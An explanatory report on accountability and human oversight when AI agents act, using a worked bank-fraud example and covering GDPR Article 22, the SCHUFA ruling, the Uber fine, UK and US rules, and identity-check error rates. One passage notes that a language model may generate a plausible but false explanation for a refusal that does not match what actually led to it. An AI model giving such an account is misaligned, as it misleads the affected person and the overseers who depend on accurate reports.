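# Accountability and oversight when AI systems act instead of only scoring

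## What changes when an AI system acts instead of giving a score?

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities have used statistical software on people for decades. For most of that time, the software produced a number or a label, such as a poor credit risk or a suspicious tax return, and staff, or a rule they had written, determined what happened next. Newer systems take the next step themselves, such as blocking an account, refusing an applicant, paying a bill or changing a record. This raises the questions of who must explain and answer for that step, and how people can understand, stop or reverse it. Data protection law, banking rules and liability law all bear on these questions, as does the technology for proving who or what is acting.

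### The basic terms

A score is a number or label that a system gives to an input. For example, an email program might rate a message as 97% likely to be junk. A threshold is the score above or below which a rule triggers a consequence. If the threshold is 95%, the program moves that message to the junk folder. An action is a step that changes something outside the system, such as a payment, a refusal, a sent message or a deleted record.

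An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, meaning software that connects the model to other systems. If a traveller types "book me a train to Leeds on Friday for under £60", an agent might search two websites in a web browser, compare the times, and fill in a payment form to buy the ticket. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, a study from the AI governance company Credo AI, distinguish agents from plain language models, which need a person to act on their output.

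The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For example, if a supermarket sifts job applications with a tool written by a software company, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and must bear consequences for it. A restaurant that makes its customers ill must answer to the food inspector and may lose its licence. The inspector will want to see the kitchen's record of fridge temperatures. The software equivalent is an audit log, which records who or what did each step, when, and under whose authority. A good log makes an explanation possible, but the accountable person or organisation must still provide it.

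Oversight is people's ability to understand, correct, stop or reverse what a system does, and it takes three forms. In approval before action, a person must agree before a step takes effect, as when a parent has to tap "allow" before a child's app purchase goes through. In supervision with power to stop, the system acts while a person watches and can interrupt, as a driving instructor can with a second brake pedal. In review afterwards, a person checks actions that have already taken effect, as a cardholder checks a monthly statement for charges to dispute. Real arrangements often fall between these forms. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on risk management in banks, describes one in which a person may step in, but the action goes ahead once a set time has passed.

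Three more terms concern identity, and people often confuse them in everyday speech. Identity verification is checking that a person is who they claim to be, usually by documents, databases or a face comparison. A car-hire clerk does it by comparing the customer's face with their driving licence. Authentication is proving that whoever is connecting holds the right credential. A cash machine authenticates by card and PIN, so it will give cash to anyone who has both. Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated person or program may do, such as withdraw up to £300 a day. A customer who gives an agent her password lets it authenticate as her, but this doesn't settle its delegated authority, meaning what she has permitted it to do in her name and within what limits.

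### One fraud detector in three designs

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A detector scores every payment and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments, so it flags 900 frauds and 4,995 honest payments. These figures are invented, but it is common in searches for something rare that most flags are wrong.

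The detector catches 900 frauds and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, which is 4,995. Only 900 of the day's 5,895 flags are therefore right, or about 15%, although the detector classifies 99.5% of all payments correctly. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a 0.5% error rate on honest payments produces far more flags than a 90% detection rate on fraudulent ones. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 900 honest payments a day, an error rate of 0.09%, which is less than a fifth of its current rate.

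Suppose first that an analyst reads the score. This bank sends payments in one batch each evening, so a person has time to check them. The analyst opens the flagged payment, checks the customer's history, may phone the customer, and then releases or stops the payment. At five minutes a case, she gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, and the bank needs about 62 analysts. A wrong flag takes five minutes of her time and sometimes leads to a confusing phone call for the customer. Analysts would still make some mistakes. If they wrongly upheld one false flag in twenty, about 250 honest payments a day would stop. Even so, a person would have looked at each of those payments and could give a reason for stopping it, provided she used her own judgement. An analyst who follows the score every time adds little, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA,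 that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Sixty-two salaries are one reason to change the design. Another is that many payments now settle in seconds, long before anyone could open the file.

If the bank lets the threshold block payments without anyone checking first, the same 4,995 errors fall on customers, who find out at the till or from an estate agent still waiting for a deposit. The bank notices more phone calls. These errors are fairly simple to fix, because the rule does one thing to one payment and a member of staff can release it when the customer calls. The bank can also easily find out who chose the cut-off. If its risk committee raised it, wrong flags might fall to 1,998 a day while the number of frauds caught fell to 750, so that 250 frauds got through instead of 100. The committee's minutes should record how it weighed inconvenienced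 customers against defrauded ones. Designs like this were common before anyone talked of AI agents. *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), an article from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that 55% of the AI uses financial firms described in a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority involved some automated decision-making.

Now the bank gives the alerts to an agent to resolve, with access to the payment system, the customer database, outgoing mail and the case files. When a payment is flagged, the agent freezes the account, writes to the customer to report suspected fraud, and closes the case. This is a clear improvement for the 900 real frauds, because a thief who controls an account can try again within minutes. A freeze stops those later attempts, while blocking the payment stops only the first.

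The same error now does much more harm to the 4,995 honest customers. Their cards stop working, their standing orders fail, and a landlord adds a late fee. If a freeze lasts two days on average, and each flag concerns a different customer, about 9,990 honest people are locked out of their money at any moment. The letter has told each of them that their bank suspects fraud. The closed case has left the queue, so no member of staff has a reason to open it until the customer complains. Whoever does open it will read the agent's account of what happened. In an article on financial regulation, Steven Rees Davies and Matthew Perriment (2026), lawyers at Carey Olsen Bermuda, describe the general problem that an agent's evidence comes from the system under examination and can be wrong in ways that nobody has cause to check.

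The agent is not always the worse option, because it can do some of the analyst's checking before it acts. If it correctly cleared four in five of the wrong flags, 999 honest customers a day would lose the use of their accounts, compared with 4,995 who lose a single payment under the blocking rule. Fewer people would be harmed, but more severely. Which is better depends on how long a freeze lasts and how quickly the bank answers the phone, neither of which is a property of the AI.

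Parts of this design are already in operation. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) claims that agentic fraud detection is running in the live contact centres of British financial firms, though techUK is a trade association with an incentive to make adoption sound advanced. PYMNTS's trade press article *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI* describes agents that compile and document money-laundering and customer-check investigations, work that analysts used to do by hand. In TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an executive at UiPath, which sells automation software, warned that one incorrect detail could trigger an account restriction, a message to the customer or a report to a regulator before anyone noticed.

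### What is new when the system acts

The most visible change is when review happens. With the analyst, it comes before the consequence, but with the blocking rule and the agent it comes afterwards, if at all. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that a person can catch a predictive model's wrong number, whereas an agent with access to live systems can cause a financial loss, a data breach or harm to a customer "before any human review occurs". Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, raised a similar concern. She told Reuters for *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the new risk lies mainly in "the ability for something to be done at pace".

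An agent's errors also repeat more widely than a person's. An analyst with a mistaken habit applies it to 96 cases a day, and her 61 colleagues have different habits, whereas an agent applies its mistaken habit to all 5,895 cases. If a large landlord changed banks and the agent treated the unfamiliar account number as a sign of fraud, every tenant who paid the new account on the first of the month could lose access to their money that morning. Among 62 analysts, someone would probably have noticed the number of tenants in the queue within a few hours. When several agents work together, the error can spread further, because a second agent that sets credit limits may treat the freeze as reliable information about the customer. Elsayed and Jones, drawing on earlier work on AI governance, call this a cascade, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input.

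Some steps cannot be undone, even when the bank can correct its records. The bank can lift a freeze in a second, but it cannot bring back the flat that went to another buyer while the deposit was stuck. It can apologise for the letter but not unsend it. Sometimes the record itself cannot be restored. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in large companies, and one fear they report is that a failing agent with "write access", meaning permission to change records, could for instance delete a database for good. Ten interviews can show what worries people in that job, but not how often such failures happen. A bank can still establish whether a step is reversible before it gives an agent the means to take it.

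An agent chooses which steps to take, whereas a blocking rule does the same thing every time. A language model generates its output piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same alert on different days may lead the agent to consult different records, in a different order, and reach a different result. Narayanan and Nagaraj explain how this limits testing. The bank can run its detector on a million past payments and count the mistakes, and that count will hold until someone changes the detector, but a test of the agent covers only the sequences of steps that came up during the test. The provider can also change the underlying model while the bank changes nothing. Narayanan and Nagaraj base their case for new controls on reasoning and a simulation with 17 agents, not on records from a working bank, but the point about testing follows directly from how such systems work.

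Last, the final human choice moves further away from the person it affects. The analyst decides on a specific payment minutes before it leaves. A committee approved the blocking rule months ago for payments in general, though the rule did fix what would happen to each one. With the agent, people chose a goal, tools, permissions and a supplier, and none of those choices settled that this customer's account would be frozen. Several people in several departments, and at least one other company, may have made them. Financial firms, their suppliers and their supervisors disagree about who is then responsible. In a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and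 vendors more often wanted to decide responsibility case by case.

### Degrees of autonomy

People can stay involved when an AI agent acts. Engineers have long graded how independently machines operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are a later, related scale. A widely used scale for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has built an agent to operate without involving its user, and it names each level after the user's remaining role.

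| Level | The user's role | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The analyst handles the case and has the agent fetch a payment history |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The agent checks the payee while the analyst telephones the customer |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the case and prompts the analyst for what she knows about the customer |
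| 4 | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a signature | The agent does everything, but needs a click before it freezes the account |
| 5 | Observer: can read the log and switch the agent off | The agent freezes, writes and closes; the analyst can read about it |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels in the bank. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can access every system in the bank but stops to check with the analyst has low autonomy and high agency. Autonomy and agency both matter for the customer whose account was frozen, and a bank that wants to limit the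 damage can remove tools as well as add approvals.

At level 5 the only control is an emergency switch that shuts down all the agent's activity. An analyst who sees that one customer's account was wrongly frozen cannot correct that case through the agent. Level 4 looks much safer, though Feng and colleagues list as an open question how to keep people from approving the agent's actions without checking them.

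The scale has limits for questions of accountability. The "user" is whoever gave the agent its task, so in the fraud example it is the bank's employee. The scale leaves out the customer, so an agent can be at level 3 for the bank while the person whose money it is has no say. The scale also grades whole agents, while a bank would sensibly grade each action, with one setting for looking up an address and another for freezing an account. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to this by separating permission from independence. An agent may have permission to take part in an action and still be unable to complete it until a person confirms.

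An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to assign. Feng and colleagues propose that testers first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent could end up at level 3 because its developer built it to consult people or because it is not good enough to work alone, and the test does not cleanly distinguish these reasons.

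### Software sold as "agentic", and how much of it is in use

Rees Davies and Perriment think agents pose a serious challenge to regulation, but they concede that "much of what is marketed as agentic is not". They distinguish automation that executes instructions from a system that receives an objective and chooses how to reach it. One practical test is whether someone at the bank can write down in advance every step the software will take for every kind of alert. If so, the software is following rules, even if it is sold as an agent. A script that always freezes the account, sends the same letter and closes the case only follows rules, though it would pass for an agent in a sales demonstration.

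A customer sees no difference between a script and an AI agent, because the account is frozen either way. Any automated action can take effect before anyone reviews it, be repeated at scale and be irreversible, and sceptics are right that none of this requires a language model. An agent differs from a script because nobody specified its steps in advance and its actions are further removed from the last human choice. Both differences affect how the bank can explain the freeze. It can explain a script's action by producing the script, but to explain an agent's action it needs a log of what happened in that case and someone who can interpret it.

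Official definitions do not always separate systems that choose their own actions from software that follows fixed rules. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, describes agentic AI in the glossary to its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) as systems that use large language models and act with a high level of autonomy to perform specific actions "based on certain rules". Under this description, a bank could in good faith report that it uses agentic AI when its software makes very few choices of its own.

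This looseness also affects the statistics. The best 2026 figure for finance comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. Of these firms, 52% said they were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The 23% figure is more useful here because a pilot may never touch a customer's account. All these figures are self-reported, and firms that answer a long questionnaire about AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than the rest.

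AI use is much less common outside finance. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind, and only 10% of those users described their use as extensive. It gives no separate figure for agents. The ONS notes that surveys of senior executives give far higher rates, around 71% of British firms in one survey, partly because executives answer for the whole company, while bottom-up surveys pick up direct use by workers or particular departments. When Technopolis Group and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 British businesses for the government in early 2025, 16% used any AI, and agentic AI was the least used kind. The share will have risen since, but nobody has yet published an official count of how many British businesses let an AI system act for them.

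## When does the law treat a score as a decision?

Under European data protection law, whether a decision falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, depends on how far a person took part in the decision and how seriously it affects someone. Whether the software counts as an agent makes no difference. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that France barred its courts in 1978 from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and that an EU directive widened the principle in 1995. The current version has applied since May 2018.

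### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, such as when a public authority refuses a benefit. A similarly significant effect is harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

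The word "solely" would be easy to evade if any employee's click counted as human involvement. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this with joint guidelines in 2017, which require meaningful involvement, "not a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. If the analyst in the bank fraud example upheld all 96 of the flags she handles in a day, when only about 15 are likely to be real frauds, the bank's decisions would still be automated despite her involvement.

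Despite the prohibition, an organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could authorise, so a bank that freezes accounts automatically would probably look first for a law that allows it. An organisation may base a significant automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or where a law permits it on grounds of substantial public interest.

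Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people that they make automated decisions, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Anyone can also request this information under Article 15, the right of access. According to Rijo, most people learn through such requests that software decided their case.

### The loan behind the SCHUFA ruling

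The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private German company, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA supplies its business customers with scores that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a debt. It calculates each score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

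The woman, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores. It refused to say which factors it had used or how much weight each carried, claiming these were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

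The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that the preamble uses the word broadly enough to include "a measure", so it could cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software evaluated people automatically. To assess the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. A score with that much influence affects the person significantly, even though another company sends the refusal.

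The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the lender how the score worked, but lenders generally do not know. SCHUFA does know, but it would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing. The Court said that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of organisations circumventing Article 22.

Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and the Court confirmed that it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A credit agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores therefore needs one of the article's exceptions before it produces them. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law supplied one. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores but not who may create them.

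The "draws strongly" test depends on how the lender behaves, which the agency does not control. Two banks might receive the same low score from SCHUFA, and one might refuse 97 of every 100 such applicants while the other reads their files and refuses 40. The score would then be a decision in the first bank's cases and perhaps not in the second's. The Court did not say what percentage would count as drawing strongly. To know whether it is complying, an agency would have to ask its customers how often they depart from its scores, and customers that never do so have little reason to admit it.

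### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case from Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why. The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand. It need not hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. The Court suggested that an organisation could show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a customer might learn that she failed because she had moved house twice in a year, and would have passed with one move.

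An organisation can no longer refuse to explain a score just by claiming trade secrecy. Rijo explains that it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. SCHUFA gave OQ a broad outline and refused to say more, which would probably fail this test. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

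The requirement to explain what the organisation actually applied is hard to meet when an AI agent makes the decision. A language model will readily write a plausible reason for a refusal afterwards, but that text is newly generated and may not match what led to the refusal. An organisation that passed it on unchecked could give the customer a clear but false explanation.

### Uber's scores and thresholds

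In both credit cases, one organisation produced a score and another used it. In Uber's case, a single company's software scored people and then acted on the scores. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the Dutch Data Protection Authority issued its decision on 17 August 2026. It fined Uber €824,990,000, the second largest fine under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds, Article 22 and the duty to inform people when collecting their data.

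The complaint came from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber's software scored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts when a score crossed a threshold. A first flag led to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to a permanent one. A driver could be suspected of fraud for, say, taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. The regulator found that no person took part in these decisions and that Uber had not adequately told drivers that software was making them.

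Uber says it will appeal, and it disputes part of the account. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, says Uber maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one practice in one year, so it doesn't show how many drivers the temporary fraud suspensions affected. Uber also says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

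If the regulator is right about temporary suspensions of taxi drivers, an automated step can be a significant decision even if the organisation later reverses it. A bank customer who cannot use her money for two days has a similar complaint, though a court might give more weight to a driver's loss of all income than to her late rent payment.

### Which of forty steps is the decision?

With a threshold rule, it is fairly clear where the decision is made. Suppose instead that a lender gives its loan applications to an AI agent, which takes forty steps on one of them. It reads the form, requests bank statements, checks the address with an outside service, obtains a credit score, compares the applicant's salary with pay for similar jobs and, at step 40, sends a refusal without any employee having seen the file.

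The refusal is a decision on any reading, and the lender made it. Article 22 applies to the controller, the person or organisation that determines why and how to use personal data, and software can't be a controller. The lender chose to have an agent handle loan applications, so it can't say that the agent decided. It also doesn't help the lender that none of the first 39 steps looks important by itself. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly so that two companies couldn't escape responsibility by dividing a process between them, and it would be odd if one company could escape it by dividing the process internally.

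An earlier step can count as a separate decision when another organisation performs it. Suppose the address service returns the label "unverified" at step 12. If the lender refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with this label and 20 of every 100 without it, the label plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. The address service may need an exception under Article 22 and may have to give the applicant an explanation. If the lender refuses only 30 of every 100 applicants with the label, the service has a much better argument that it only supplied information.

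This test is harder to apply to an agent than to a bank with a fixed lending policy. SCHUFA's influence was visible as a pattern across many applications that banks handled in the same way. An agent may refuse one applicant because of the address service's label and ignore the same label in the next case. A log would show that the agent received the label, but not how much difference it made. Because the agent's results vary, the lender could investigate by rerunning the application several times with the label and several times without it. If the agent refuses in nine runs out of ten with the label and in two out of ten without it, the label probably decided the case. These reruns would also produce the kind of explanation that the Court suggested in the Austrian case.

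How the ruling applies to the company that provides the underlying language model is less clear. SCHUFA calculated a value about OQ for lenders to use, whereas a model provider usually runs a general model on the lender's instructions and has no view about any applicant, which makes it a poor candidate for decision-maker. But the provider may know things about the model's behaviour that the lender cannot find out, and the applicant has no obvious right to ask the provider for them. This resembles the gap that the Court wanted to close in 2023, but the Court did not say who should close this one.

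Adding an employee review at step 39 would not necessarily take the lender outside Article 22. If the employee sees only the agent's one-page summary, she can notice a strange conclusion but not that the agent misread a bank statement at step 6. Her review is more likely to be meaningful if she can open the original documents, has time to do so and sometimes overrules the agent. The EU AI Act has separate requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems.

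### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make significant automated decisions without first finding an exception, provided that it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction closer to the old Article 22 remains for sensitive data.

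In Germany, the bank in the fraud example would need a law, a contractual necessity or the customer's explicit consent before it could freeze accounts automatically. In Britain, it could freeze them as long as customers could afterwards reach a person able to reconsider the decision.

Under the British provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, though British courts need not follow it because the Court of Justice gave it after Brexit. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

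California's rules are more specific. The state's privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and the main duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover automated decision-making technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee with 20 seconds per case and no access to the file would not meet these conditions.

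Businesses covered by the Californian rules must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules cover lending, but their reach in banking is limited because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank knows about its account holders.

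Colorado's original 2024 AI law used a wider test. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, which could include a system that assisted a human decision-maker and could alter the outcome. An analyst's genuine use of her own judgement would not have exempted the system. The state postponed the law and then revised it in 2026, so the 2024 wording is not a guide to companies' present duties.

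Lenders throughout the United States have a much older duty that applies whether or not a human is involved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. A letter saying only that the applicant's score was too low does not meet the requirement. Because the refusal itself triggers the duty, no one has to determine which of the forty steps was the decision.

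US law also deals differently with the gap that troubled the Court of Justice. When a lender refuses credit on the basis of a credit report and score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to identify the agency and give the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it. The applicant gets this information from the lender without having to establish who made the decision. The Act does not give her a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

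| Rule | Starting point | What human involvement means | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Prohibition with exceptions | Meaningful review by someone able to change the outcome, according to the authorities' guidelines | Since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permission with safeguards; tighter for sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of profiling | Since 5 February 2026 |
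| California, automated decision-making rules | Permission with notice, access and often an opt-out | The reviewer understands the output, considers other information and can change the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| US, credit refusal notices | The lender must give specific reasons | Irrelevant: the duty applies to human and automated refusals alike | Since the 1970s |

The American credit rule is the easiest of these to apply to an agent, but it gives the applicant the least power. She learns the reason for the refusal and can correct a factual error, but the lender does not have to change its decision. Article 22 gives her more power, but only if someone first establishes that no person had a meaningful part in the refusal.

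### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The EU may move some way towards the British position. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. According to *Beyond Simplification*, a critique by the European digital rights network EDRi, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision.

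EDRi warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Its concern about necessity is well founded in the text. If an online lender could employ people to assess applications, the current wording lets an applicant argue that automation is merely convenient rather than necessary, and the amendment would remove that argument. But a person could in principle assess almost any application, given enough time and staff, so the contract exception would hardly ever apply if read very strictly. How much the change matters therefore depends on how seriously organisations take the remaining safeguards, above all the right to human intervention.

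The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position on this more than once. The first compromise draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent removal of the change to Article 22. An amendment was back by 17 April. An explanatory note of that date, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), said that several governments had asked for a compromise. It set out one that kept the prohibition, its exceptions and the wording about a person's right.

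The April compromise placed the looser idea of necessity in recital 38, part of the preamble, under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. This is weaker than the Commission's version because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create separate rules. It still gives organisations much of what they wanted on contracts. EDRi had succeeded in opposing the change from a prohibition to a permission, but not in opposing the looser necessity test.

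The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position (document ST 14756/26) on 21 October 2026. Two summaries of the text, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, list changes on research, cookies, sensitive data and incident reporting. Neither mentions automated decisions. This is consistent with a modest amendment like the one in April, but it is weak evidence, because the text could contain an amendment that the summaries left out.

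The April wording may also have changed, since European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* records further drafts on 3 September and 2 October. It follows a different clause of the package, on using personal data for AI, which the Council's drafters moved from an article to a recital in May and back to an article in September. Article 22 could have been revised in a similar way. The April compromise is the clearest published account of what governments were prepared to accept, but the final wording may differ.

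The European Parliament has been more protective so far. In June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft is not Parliament's position, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported after the Council's vote that Parliament had not yet adopted one. It also cited the privacy group noyb's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members want to keep the present ones. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position. Until the two institutions agree on an amendment and it takes effect, Article 22 keeps its present wording, and the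 SCHUFA ruling still binds lenders and credit agencies.

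## What protects a person whom an automated identity check refuses?

A bank must verify an applicant's identity before opening an account, and many banks now use software to do this online. If the software wrongly refuses her, she may never learn which part of the check went wrong. Her protection depends on who runs the check, why it failed, and whether a person with better evidence can review her case. Article 22 of the GDPR may restrict the refusal as an automated decision, but anti-money-laundering law and technical standards contain more specific rules.

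### How an online identity check works

Suppose a nurse applies for a bank account on her phone. The app asks for her name, date of birth, address and a photograph of her passport. Software checks the passport's layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the printed details with the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page. It may also look her up in official records or a commercial database. So far, the bank has established only that a genuine passport exists in that name.

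To check whether the passport is hers, the app asks for a selfie, often a short video in which she turns her head. One program looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph, a mask or a generated video. Another converts the faces in the selfie and the passport photograph into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. If the score is above a set threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divide this process into three stages: resolution, which singles out one person; validation, which tests the evidence; and verification, which links the evidence to the applicant.

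A bank must do more, because the law requires customer due diligence. It compares the nurse's name with lists of people under financial sanctions and asks what she wants the account for. If she shares a name with someone on a list, the software may raise an alert that an employee has to clear by comparing dates of birth. The bank then accepts her, refuses her or asks for more evidence. If it suspects a crime, it must also report her to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects such reports.

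### Two kinds of error

A false match happens when the software treats photographs of two people as the same person, which would let a thief open an account with the nurse's stolen passport. A false non-match happens when it fails to recognise two photographs of one person, which would stop the nurse from opening an account herself. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so a bank that wants to stop more thieves will also refuse more genuine applicants unless it improves the software or the photographs.

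Suppose 100,000 genuine people apply and the false non-match rate is 0.5%. The software refuses 500 of them. If everyone could try three times and each attempt were independent, the chance of failing all three would be 0.005³, or one in eight million, and probably nobody would be refused.

Someone who fails once is more likely to fail again, because each attempt uses the same face, passport photograph and phone camera. Suppose 400 of the 500 people failed for a lasting reason, such as a nine-year-old passport photograph, and have a 90% chance of failing each further attempt. The other 100 failed because of a passing reflection and succeed on the second try. After two more attempts, 324 people are still locked out (400 × 0.9 × 0.9). The retries have helped about a third of those refused, and another attempt would help few of the rest. More attempts also give a thief more chances, so services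 limit them.

### Measured error rates and differences between groups

False non-match rates vary with the photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate in NIST's evaluations of about one in 1,000 attempts, depending on conditions. It also gives a higher rate, one error in several hundred attempts, for the best systems under ideal conditions. At these rates, a system checking 100,000 genuine applicants would wrongly refuse between 100 and several hundred at the first attempt.

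NIST's continuing tests of face recognition algorithms probably understate the errors of a check on a phone. According to NIST's page *FRTE Demographics*, the tests measure false non-matches by comparing medium-quality airport immigration photographs with high-quality portraits. A selfie taken in a dark kitchen may be worse than either. A bank may also be running old software. In conference slides, Grother, who works on the NIST tests, charted large gains in one developer's accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and listed the continued use of older algorithms as a risk.

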